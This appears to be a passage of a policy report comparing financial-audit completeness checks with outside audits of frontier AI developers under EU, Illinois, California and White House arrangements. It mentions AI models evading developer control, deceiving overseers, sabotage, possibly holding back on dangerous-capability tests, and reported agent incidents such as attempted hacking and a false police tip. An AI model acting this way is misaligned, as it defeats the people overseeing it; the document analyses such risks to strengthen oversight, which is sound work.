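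X then replaced FTI with BDO, according to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025). Other auditors will have noticed the change, though it doesn't prove that X was punishing a critical auditor.

Auditors also excluded most of the technical subject matter. EY did not express an opinion or "any form of assurance" on the design, operation and monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports on TikTok and LinkedIn. These algorithms include the recommender systems that choose what users see, and critics regard those systems as a main source of the risks. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the first assessments and audits largely gave too little consideration to platform design and were not specific about their data, metrics and methods. CERRE's *Evaluating systemic risk management under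 the DSA* similarly describes auditors checking whether platforms have processes and policies in place for their systemic-risk duties.

Brown and Holznagel blame different things. Brown, who wants to use ISAE 3000 for AI systems, argues that the assurance framework worked but that criteria for the actual behaviour of algorithms were "largely absent". Auditing firms had to build them from the law and their own ideas of what was sufficient. Brown's firm sells AI audits and lobbied the Commission to base the DSA audits on ISAE 3000, so he has an interest in saying that the framework worked. His claim about the missing criteria is more credible because it weakens the case for praising the audits.

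Holznagel replies, in effect, that the act itself gave auditors criteria and they refused to interpret them. EY's agreement with Meta excluded opinions of legal interpretation and left ambiguous terms for Meta to define. The act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post manifestly illegal content. Facebook's threshold starts at seven infringements in a year, which leads to a 24-hour block in the affected country, and EY tested Facebook against the company's own definitions. The act also requires Facebook to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling, and campaigners complained that users' choice of this feed did not persist. EY didn't mention the problem, and Holznagel attributes this to EY having no view of what an effective choice would require.

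Both are partly right. FTI tested the clarity of X's terms and conditions with published readability measures, which shows that an auditor could sometimes turn a vague duty into a usable test. No comparable measure exists for deciding whether a platform has found every serious risk to an election, but an auditor could still have used research, complaints and regulators' findings to check which known risks the platform had left out. Holznagel points out that the Commission's detailed audit rules require auditors to analyse whether the platform "diligently identified" its risks. The same rules describe mostly procedural checks, which makes the auditors' narrow reading easier to understand.

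Outside comparisons remain limited. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) examined the reports on all nineteen services and found significant difficulties in verifying the platforms' transparency practices. The first joint report by European regulators could have supplied an independent list of risks, but *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) describes it as largely a descriptive compilation. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive development on civic discourse and elections in the second round of risk assessments, published in November 2025.

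### Checking a result and checking how someone chose it

Suppose a chemicals company considers 40 possible risks to its neighbours, scores them and reports on the 10 highest. An assurance provider checks the process and finds that all 40 risks have scores, the arithmetic is right, the company interviewed the residents it said it had interviewed, and the board approved the list. The provider can properly conclude that the company followed its method.

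Another provider first makes its own list of risks from court records, complaints to the local council and reports by similar companies. It finds 12. Nine are among the 10 that the company reported, the company scored one just below the threshold, and two, including an old waste pit, are not on the company's list of 40. The company must now explain the three omissions, and no amount of checking of the first kind would have revealed the waste pit.

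The second provider has used a reciprocal population, as an auditor does with payments made after year-end, but its job is harder. When an auditor finds an unrecorded December bill, it belongs in the accounts under the accounting rules. When the provider finds the waste pit, it still has to persuade the company that the pit is serious enough to report, and reasonable experts may disagree. A provider that avoids this argument will tend to assess only the process, especially if the company pays its fee and can hire someone else.

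Checking the process is still worthwhile. It can expose a company that skipped the work, as FTI's report on X suggests, and it creates a record of who rejected a subject and why, which is useful if the harm later occurs. But if the opinion covers only the process, readers cannot treat a subject's absence from the report as evidence that the subject is unimportant. They would need to see the rejected subjects and the reasons, or a statement from the provider that it searched independently for omissions and where it looked.

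## What outside assessors of AI developers are asked to cover

An outside assessor has the strongest grounds to report that a risk is missing when a rule already lists it. Several authorities now write such rules for frontier AI developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that train the most capable general-purpose models), and the developers write many of their own. Most of these documents date from 2025 or 2026, and as of December 2026 some of their most important duties have not taken effect.

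### The EU's four named risks, and the developer's additions

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers can show they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

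That chapter requires every signatory to examine four systemic risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also look for other risks, starting from broad areas such as public health and fundamental rights and drawing on past incidents, similar models and information from the Commission's AI Office. The Code's examples to consider include concentration of power and threats to mental health and democratic processes. The developer decides which of these other risks count as systemic for its model.

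For each systemic risk, the developer must normally have qualified independent evaluators test the model alongside its own staff. It may do without them if the model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable. The evaluators test the model for the risks on the list but don't have to judge whether the list is complete.

The AI Office is better placed to question the developer's list of risks, because the developer must send the Office a report explaining how it identified them. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to a risk, and the Commission can then do its own evaluation of the model. But the panel can only raise a risk it has some reason to suspect. Financial auditing has no close equivalent to this process for a single company's accounts, and the auditor is usually the last outsider to examine them before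 publication.

### Illinois, where the legislature defines the risk

Illinois is the first American state to require annual outside audits of frontier developers, under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law largely follows earlier ones in California and New York, neither of which requires an audit. The audit requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets those conditions, whichever is later.

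The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines the risk it covers in two steps. The developer's model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
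- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Suppose a chatbot encourages 200 vulnerable users to harm themselves, in separate conversations over a year. That isn't a single incident and doesn't fit the three routes, so the developer's framework can leave it out and still comply. An auditor who learned of it would have no deviation to report.

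Within the definition, the developer makes most of the choices. It must publish and follow a framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks and decides whether to release a model. The auditor reports on whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assesses its internal controls. For example, a developer might decide that a model is dangerous only if it answers 90% of a set of weapons questions correctly. If the model answers 80% correctly and the developer applied its threshold properly, the auditor can report compliance, even if most biologists would have set the threshold at 60%.

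An auditor could go further under one provision of the same section, which forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor checking compliance with the section presumably has to consider whether the developer's published account misleads by omission. The developer has a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, so the provision is more useful against a developer that found a danger and did not disclose it than against one that never looked for dangers.

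The scope of the audit is also unclear. The Illinois statute limits it to "the requirements of this Section", and the duty to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours is in a different section. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) and Latham & Watkins both describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act. On the narrower reading, an auditor would check whether the developer followed the procedures its framework must describe for identifying and responding to incidents, but not necessarily whether it reported every incident to the state. The audit could therefore miss unreported incidents, which are the Act's closest equivalent to unrecorded debts.

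The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for its work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, although the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on site. Because access is limited to what the work requires, a developer could refuse files relevant only to risks outside the definition. The auditor must tell readers what methods it used and what kinds of information it reviewed. Only the legislature can widen the definition, but from 2029 a state agency will report each year on safety incidents and may recommend changes to the Act.

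### California's voluntary assessors

California Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Before he signed it, the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, described a voluntary framework in which independent verification organisations would assess AI systems and the state would convene working groups to help identify safety standards. California laws usually take effect on 1 January of the following year, so in December 2026 the framework has probably not begun to operate.

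According to a California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the law, a covered audit either checked an AI system against state law or assessed it under an "advanced safety standard". If the enacted law works the same way, these organisations will take their scope from a document that other people wrote. Whether the document is complete would then depend largely on the working groups, and a company that dislikes the standard can decline to take part.

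*California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (Ramos) reports that Newsom signed two bills on AI audits and assessments that day. The second appears to have been AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, it would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and given the public a way to report misconduct by them. Such rules can remove dishonest auditors, but they don't specify which risks auditors should examine.

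Other American proposals would make outside review mandatory. A bill in the New York State Senate would give "third party verifiers" access to a large developer's unredacted documents and let the developer choose its own verifier until 2029. In Congress, a bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

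### The White House accord and the embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports.

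The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text. Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", but the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company monitors its models for attempts to attack outside computers but not for deception of its own staff. An auditor who finds that the existing monitoring works as intended can give a clean report without mentioning that nothing monitors for deception.

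Under the accord, controls should cover "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and stop models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The word "like" leaves open what else belongs on the list and who may add to it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to set standards. The companies under audit would therefore write the criteria. Assurance standards such as ISAE 3000 deal with this problem by requiring the practitioner to judge whether the criteria are suitable. An auditor hired under the accord could do the same, but nothing in its published terms requires it.

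Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. An evaluator who works inside a company may come across a risk that nobody had listed, much as employees come across fraud at work. Whether the evaluator can investigate and publish depends on the terms of the arrangement. An evaluator whose contract covers only cyber testing may overhear a worrying conversation about biology but have no right to see the data.

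| Arrangement | Who names the risks | Who can add to them | What the outsider does |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The Code names four; the developer identifies others | The developer, with pressure from the AI Office | Tests the model for each risk the developer has identified |
| Illinois SB 315 | The legislature defines catastrophic risk; the developer sets thresholds | The legislature | Checks compliance, including with the developer's own framework |
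| California SB 813 | Standards that working groups help to identify | Probably the same groups | Assesses developers that volunteer |
| White House accord | The accord gives examples; each company designs its controls | The signatory companies | Checks that each company's controls work as intended |

### Brundage's auditors choose their own tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving the auditor much more control. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes auditing of frontier developers, and some of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research. They have a professional interest in more auditing, but they know what current assessors can and can't see.

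The proposed audits would cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, information security, and "emergent social phenomena", which include addiction to AI and AI helping people harm themselves. The last category would cover the chatbot that falls outside the Illinois definition. In each category, the auditor would verify the company's claims and evaluate its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Auditors would set their own measures and criteria and could change the scope as problems emerged.

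An auditor can also find omissions by comparing a developer with best practice. If four of five developers test whether their models can deceive their overseers and the fifth doesn't, the auditor can report the gap even though the fifth never claimed to run the test. This comparison can't reveal a risk that the whole industry has overlooked.

Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors," in which an auditor examines one part of a company and draws a conclusion about the whole. Suppose a developer runs a public chatbot with strict safeguards, while its researchers use a newer, more capable model without those safeguards to write code on the company's own servers. An auditor who tests only the chatbot could accurately report that it refuses every dangerous request, but never examine the riskier model because the company hasn't released it. A financial auditor makes a similar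 mistake by carefully checking one subsidiary's debts without asking whether there are other subsidiaries.

They propose auditing the whole organisation, including its computing hardware, its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. They accept that a single audit may cover less, as long as "the ecosystem as a whole" covers everything. It isn't clear who would be responsible for making sure it does. If one firm tests for weapons risks, another for cyberattacks and a third for the theft of models, all three reports could be accurate even though nobody had looked at harm to users. When a group of companies is audited, one firm signs the opinion on the combined accounts, so it has to ask which parts the other firms covered. The AI proposal would need someone in that position.

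### Four levels of confidence

The proposal also grades audits by how much confidence they justify, using four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors' conclusions mainly cover one system, while at higher levels they examine more of the company and rely less on what it tells them.

| Level | What distinguishes it | Status in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice in AI; more reliance on company information | Baseline for all frontier AI |
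| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on company statements, a broader view of company-wide risk | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, more systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The access an auditor needs grows with the level and scope of the audit. It can include the model's internals, records of how the company trained the model and used its computers, minutes and other governance records, and interviews with staff. The proposal suggests letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI software summarise it for them. A summary protects the company's secrets, but an auditor looking for omissions would have to check that the software had received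 all the files.

AAL-4 requires more than the reasonable assurance of a financial audit, because the auditor would have to rule out deception large enough to matter. Records of computer use might help the auditor find undisclosed models. Training a large model takes a great deal of computing power, so if a company's data centres used more than its disclosed runs required, it may have left out a model. The records would help much less in finding small changes to an existing model, which need little computing power.

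Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change. A clean report on a model could become misleading within days if the company updated the model or gave it access to new tools. Financial accounts cover a fixed period, but readers of an AI assessment usually want to know about the system they are using now.

### Confirming the developer's work or testing by other means

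The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, distinguishes three functions of outside assessment in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own evaluations. In robustness, the assessor uses its own methods. In supplementation, the assessor lends the developer expertise or staff and is less concerned with testing the developer's claims.

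Confirmation can mean rerunning the developer's tests, reviewing their design, or examining the reasoning that leads from the results to the decision. Suppose a developer sets its danger threshold at 60% on 200 questions about laboratory work, and its model scores 57%. If 57% is the model's true rate, it would score 60% or more on a second set of 200 similar questions about one time in five. Rerunning the test is therefore sensible, and the Forum recommends concentrating on results near a threshold. But if laboratory questions are a poor measure of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, every rerun will have the same fault.

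A review of the test design could find that fault. The Forum expects such reviewers to look for gaps in coverage, such as tests that check factual knowledge but not the ability to plan several steps. But they work "within the developer's framework", so they are more likely to find that a listed risk has no test than that the developer left a risk off the list.

Robustness testing gives the assessor more freedom and can expose a danger that the developer's tests were too weak to show. But it still usually tests a safety claim the developer has made. An assessor who tries a hundred new ways to get weapons advice out of a model has thoroughly tested the developer's claim about weapons advice, but hasn't tested for manipulation.

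The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from a danger threshold, with independent methods added for those closer to one. This saves money, but the developer's own tests usually determine how far a model is judged to be from the threshold. If those tests miss a capability, the model will look safe and get the lighter review. Financial auditors also plan their completeness work from an early judgement of risk, but they make that judgement themselves.

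### Internal audit and audit cards

Some omissions are easier to find from inside the company. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, the governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes that developers set up a team that checks how well the company manages risk and reports directly to the board, as internal auditors do in other large companies. The team could find weak practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and act as a contact for whistleblowers. Being a contact for whistleblowers matters most for finding omissions, because an employee who knows about an abandoned test or an unreported result can tell the team where to look.

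Schuett acknowledges that such a team adds friction, that senior managers may capture it, and that its value depends on whether its members can recognise a bad practice. The EU Code already moves in this direction by calling for signatories to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assurance. The internal team in the White House accord has the narrower task of making sure existing controls work.

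In their 2025 paper *Audit Cards*, Leon Staufer and colleagues propose a standard way to report the circumstances of an evaluation. An audit card would state who the auditors were, what they covered, how they worked, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process and who reviewed the result. Most of the existing evaluation reports the researchers examined omitted important context, including conflicts of interest and the type of access to the model.

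If a card lists only the subjects an assessor covered, and biological risks aren't among them, a reader can't tell whether the assessor ignored those risks, left them to a more qualified team, or asked for access and didn't get it. The card would be more useful if it also listed the subjects the assessor asked to examine but could not, and gave the reasons.

### What assessors have said about their own scope

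METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025. It considered whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, copy itself and operate beyond anyone's control, or sabotage the work of AI developers. METR judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk in these ways. The assessment did not cover biological weapons, so its conclusion does not apply to them.

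METR also disclosed that its conclusion relied partly on assurances from OpenAI about the model. These resemble the written representations that managers give a financial auditor, and they have the same weakness, since they come from the party being assessed. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text before publication because METR had received confidential information. METR disclosed this too, but readers can't know whether the review removed anything.

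In October 2025 METR published a review of a report in which Anthropic had assessed the risk that its own models might sabotage its work or that of its customers. METR agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed with parts of the argument. In the Forum's terms this was confirmation, because METR examined the reasoning for a claim that Anthropic had chosen to make. METR had the expertise to dispute individual steps, but it did not look for other dangers that Anthropic might have written about.

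These two assessments are unusually open about their limits. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments rely on public information and products, which rarely show whether a developer softened or withheld negative findings. Developers usually share confidential information only under individually negotiated contracts whose terms outsiders seldom see, and they can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. A developer unhappy with an assessor's questions about one risk could leave that risk out of the next contract, and the published report would not show the change.

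## Which parts of the allocation could carry over to AI evaluation

In a financial audit, managers claim that the accounts are complete, and an outside auditor looks for omissions. For this arrangement to work in AI, the developer first has to specify what it claims is complete. It could claim that its safety report lists every evaluation it ran, every incident it knows of, or every risk its model poses. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, and an incident is an event in which a system caused harm or went beyond what its operators allowed.

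| Claim | Records that could reveal an omission | What those records would still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation claim: "These are all the evaluations we ran" | Logs of computing jobs, the registry of model versions, outside contractors' reports | Tests on computers or accounts the auditor doesn't know about |
| Incident claim: "These are all the incidents we know of" | Incident tickets, staff messages, complaints from outsiders | Incidents that nobody noticed |
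| Risk claim: "These are all the risks" | No complete record; lists of past harm can reveal only known risks that the developer forgot | Dangers nobody has met or thought of |

Evaluations and known incidents have already happened, so a person or machine probably recorded them at the time. There is no such record for risks, because they concern what might happen.

### What a developer could honestly sign

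A signed list of evaluations needs a rule for what counts as an evaluation. Engineers stop tests halfway because of software faults, rerun them with different settings, and type a few dangerous questions into a chat window to see how the model responds. If the developer decides which of these count, it can drop an embarrassing result by calling the run a trial. A workable rule might count every job that runs safety-test questions on a model and mark the runs that failed.

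A signature on such a list would have much the same limited value as management's letter in an audit. The developer's letter could also cover side arrangements. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) states that OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. An auditor could ask a developer to confirm that it had no such access to any test it reports.

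The words "we know of" make the incident claim weaker than its accounting equivalent. If a company loses an electricity bill and leaves the debt out of its accounts, the accounts are incomplete even if its managers didn't know about the debt. But a developer that barely monitors its models can honestly sign a short list of known incidents. The signature is therefore of little use unless the developer also describes what it monitors and an auditor checks the description.

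A careful person could sign a statement of which risks the developer considered, where it looked for others, and which it rejected and why, but could not sign the broader risk claim.

### Why the signature isn't enough

Auditors could immediately adopt the rule that management's word is not enough evidence, because it binds only them. At the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors would take the company's statements largely at face value and could not detect undisclosed systems or deliberate concealment. At the next level, they would see samples of testing logs and could detect a developer that reports only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and the next $1 million or more.

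Under the 1986 American interpretation on completeness, work at the lowest level would not support a conclusion that nothing was missing, so a report at that level should not include one.

If an auditor discovers that a developer's signed list was wrong, Manheim and colleagues want the auditor to report this even if the developer then corrects the list, because a firm that lied to its auditors has given them reason to doubt its other claims. In financial auditing, when an auditor finds an unrecorded debt and the company records it, readers of the accounts ordinarily never hear about it, and auditors usually report suspected fraud to the company's board, not to the public. Manheim and colleagues are therefore not quite right to present their proposal as normal practice in financial auditing.

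Their rule is stricter than the one accountants follow, and it probably suits AI better. A company corrects its accounts by recording a missing debt, but a developer that adds a missing evaluation to its list may still have a testing programme whose managers choose what outsiders see.

### Looking for unlisted runs in the computing logs

Large computing clusters run under scheduling software that records who started each job, when, and how long it ran. Engineers use these logs to share chips, not to write safety reports, so a run left off the list of evaluations will probably still be in the log. This makes the log a reciprocal population.

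Suppose a developer's report lists 120 evaluation runs, and the log for the same months contains 2,400 jobs. The auditor picks 100 jobs at random and reads the code and output of each. Five are evaluations on the list, one is an evaluation that isn't on the list, and the other 94 are something else, such as training or data processing. Projected to the whole log, this gives:

- listed evaluations: 5 ÷ 100 × 2,400 = 120
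- unlisted evaluations: 1 ÷ 100 × 2,400 = 24

The projection of 120 matches the developer's list, which suggests that the auditor and the developer are counting the same kind of job. The projection of 24 unlisted runs is much less certain because the sample contained only one, and the 95% range is roughly 1 to 130. The auditor may have found the only unlisted run, or the developer may have left out more runs than it reported. If there are 24, a sample of 100 will miss all of them about 36% of the time, and the auditor will then project zero.

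A larger sample narrows the range. Six unlisted runs in a sample of 600 jobs would also project to 24 in total, but with a range of about 10 to 50. Software could go through all 2,400 jobs and remove the sampling error, though someone would still have to decide which jobs count as evaluations. An engineer may have labelled an evaluation "debug", or run a few test questions inside a long training job.

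The log may also be incomplete, for example because a contractor tested the model on its own computers or a team rented machines from a cloud company. An auditor can check the log against the total computing time, much as auditors check a list of payments against the bank balance. Suppose the developer's 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the logged jobs used 620,000 and repairs and idle time account for 60,000, the remaining 40,000 need an explanation. This check could reveal a large hidden training run. But 24 unlisted evaluations of 50 chip-hours each would use only 1,200, which an auditor would not notice in a gap of that size.

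Omitting the unlisted run hardly matters if it stopped after two minutes because of a software fault. If it showed the model giving usable weapons advice, omitting it matters more than omitting any number of such failed runs. We can't tell from the projection of 24 which kind the others are.

The test also gives no information about dangers that nobody evaluated. If the developer never tested whether the model deceives its supervisors, the log contains no job for that test, and every evaluation in the log could still match the list.

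### Choosing which score to publish

Leaving evaluations out of a report matters partly because scores vary by chance. Suppose a developer treats a model as dangerous if it answers at least 60% of 200 weapons questions correctly, and the model's true rate is 62%. The model would score below 60% on about one set of questions in four. If the developer tries five sets and publishes only the lowest score, that score will be below the threshold more than three times in four. An assessor who checked the published score would find nothing wrong with it.

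The best evidence of this kind of selection comes from Chatbot Arena, a test on which companies want high scores. Users of the website put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and the operators rank the models from the votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the operators let some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the score of the version they chose. Meta tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama 4, or 43 including a separate ranking for image tasks.

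The companies hadn't published a list of these versions. The researchers identified them by collecting about 5,800 randomly sampled contests from the website between January and March 2025. They could find the omissions because the website's records didn't come from the companies.

They also submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. One pair of copies can't show the average gain from choosing the better score. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and a rough calculation from that margin suggests that, through luck alone, the better of two identical copies would beat the average by about 6 points and the best of 27 by about 20.

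The size of the advantage in practice is disputed. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 private versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena, which operates the website, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated numbers are unrelated to Chatbot Arena. Several of the paper's researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking.

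The operators' main defence is that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison replied that this misses the central point, because a company can still try dozens of versions and release the one that scores best. His objection seems right, however many points the practice adds.

The website's rules did not require companies to publish every score, so the unpublished scores were not omissions in the accounting sense. Singh and colleagues recommend that the operators permanently publish every result, including results for private versions, and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Permanent publication would give the ranking a completeness rule that the operators could enforce from their own records.

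Companies had an incentive to choose among scores, the rules allowed it, and outsiders discovered the practice only because someone outside the companies held the records. Developers that test their own models for dangerous abilities have a similar incentive, and usually nobody outside the developer has the records. This doesn't show that any developer has hidden a dangerous result.

### Writing to outsiders

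To confirm a company's debts, an auditor writes directly to its suppliers and banks. For AI, the closest equivalents are the contractors who test models and the cloud companies that rent out computers. An AI auditor could ask each contractor to list all the work it did for the developer that year, including reports the developer didn't publish. The most useful letters might go to testing firms that the safety report doesn't mention, just as a financial auditor may learn the most from suppliers whose recorded balance is zero.

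To do this, the auditor needs to know which firms to ask. Brundage and colleagues note that developers' reports sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them. Contracts may also forbid evaluators to answer. Manheim and colleagues want confidentiality agreements between developers and their auditors to be public, so that readers know what an auditor may be unable to disclose. Publishing the agreements with every testing contractor too would make the letters more useful. A developer that refused to release a contractor from its agreement would be restricting the audit.

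A supplier with an unpaid bill wants the auditor to know about it, but a testing firm with an unpublished report usually wants another contract from the same developer, so it may answer briefly or not at all. If the developer ran the tests on its own machines, there is no outside party to ask.

### Incidents that surface after the report

AI incidents, like debts left out of financial statements, often come to light after the reporting date. In 2026, developers announced several incidents that had happened months earlier. They found some in their own reviews and announced others after outsiders noticed them.

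An Anthropic model performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety Since the Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) dates the incident to 18 July and Anthropic's disclosure to 9 October. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, an opinion newsletter and a weaker source, adds that Anthropic found the incident on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. If those dates are right, Anthropic took 72 days to find the incident and another 9 to tell the police. A signed list of all the incidents it knew of on 31 August would have been truthful but would have omitted this one.

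Outsiders can find different incidents than the developer does. According to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety since the attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that a review had found its agents interacting with several US government websites in unexpected ways. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. An auditor would want to know how many incidents turned up in both searches, because a small overlap would suggest that both had missed many others.

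Manifold Security, which sells protection against such failures, keeps a list of publicly reported incidents. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the list had 59 incidents by 30 October 2026, and the median time from the first harmful action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases. The median is probably too low, because the list can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed yet, and those have the longest delays.

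These delays make it hard to choose how long to wait before issuing the report. An auditor who waited 30 days would probably miss most incidents that happened on the last day of the period. An auditor who waited 70 days would learn of only about half of them, even among those that eventually become public, and the developer might have released another model by then. It may work better to issue the report promptly and require the developer to correct it when older incidents come to light.

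Accountants also distinguish between later events that reveal a problem that existed on the reporting date and later events that create a new one. Suppose a developer reports on a model in March, and in April someone finds a way to get weapons advice from it. If the March model already had the weakness, the report was incomplete. If an April update caused it, the report was right but no longer describes the model in use.

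Auditors would also need a definition of an incident. On 16 September, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems. Ten days later, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The six and the tens of thousands cover different groups and almost certainly count different things, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

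Manheim and colleagues argue that a responsible AI company's own monitoring should catch some safety failures, so an auditor should treat a lack of reported failures as a red flag. A financial auditor might be similarly suspicious of a manufacturer that reported no late invoices.

### The auditor's own list of risks

For the risk claim, the most useful part of auditing is the requirement that auditors assess the risks themselves. An AI auditor could write its own list of dangers before reading the developer's, drawing on published research, other developers' reports and past incidents. In the flowchart experiment, the auditors who did best likewise worked without the client's completed matrix.

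Brundage and colleagues similarly checked their own proposal by comparing its four categories of risk with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. The categories covered every incident except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did not cause very significant harm. This is a reasonable check for forgotten categories. But broad categories can cover an incident that a developer never thought to test for, and the database includes only harms that have already happened.

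An auditor could also ask the developer to predict a model's abilities before training it, then compare the prediction with the test results, a method Manheim and colleagues mention. If the model did as well as predicted in general science but far worse on dangerous biology, the auditor would have reason to suspect that the biology test was too weak or that the model was holding back. The comparison helps find a bad test of a danger the developer has already listed, but it is much less likely to reveal a danger missing from the list.

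Financial auditors have more than a century of experience with how companies hide debts, and new methods are often variations on old ones. AI auditors have much less experience to draw on. Manheim's group gives the example of AutoGPT, a program from early 2023 that combined several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Until then, people had assumed that text-only models couldn't do this, and no internal audit had tested for it. An outside auditor in 2022 would probably have made the same assumption.

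A list of risks can also become incomplete without any change in the developer or the model. A model that writes computer code may pose little biological danger until someone else releases better software for designing organisms. A balance sheet describes a company on one date, and later changes belong in the next balance sheet. But a model stays in use after the report, so its users need to know about dangers that arise later.

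### When a developer restricts the audit

Auditors of AI developers could adopt the qualified opinion and the disclaimer of opinion without new science. They would need a contract that lets them publish a refusal to give an opinion and the reason for it. They would also need a rule against accepting an audit whose limits would prevent them from reaching a conclusion, as financial auditors generally have. Without that rule, a developer could avoid a public refusal by agreeing to a narrow audit in advance.

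Brundage and colleagues go further and propose that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with arbitration for disputes. They cite the financial standards on modified opinions as precedent, but those standards are milder. Under them, a refusal leads at most to a disclaimer or a resignation, while an adverse inference treats the refusal itself as evidence. Such an inference seems fair when a developer withholds ordinary job logs, but less so when it refuses to hand over material that could help someone steal its model.

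A company that can't get a clean audit opinion may lose its loans or its stock market listing, while an AI developer in a voluntary scheme mainly risks bad publicity. Qualified opinions would probably change developers' behaviour only if insurers, large customers or regulators required clean ones.

### What accountants can rely on

Accountants can identify an omission because the reporting framework defines what belongs in the accounts. In AI, evaluators and clients usually work out the criteria for each engagement, according to *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI systems. The essay quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, saying she helps to define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time".

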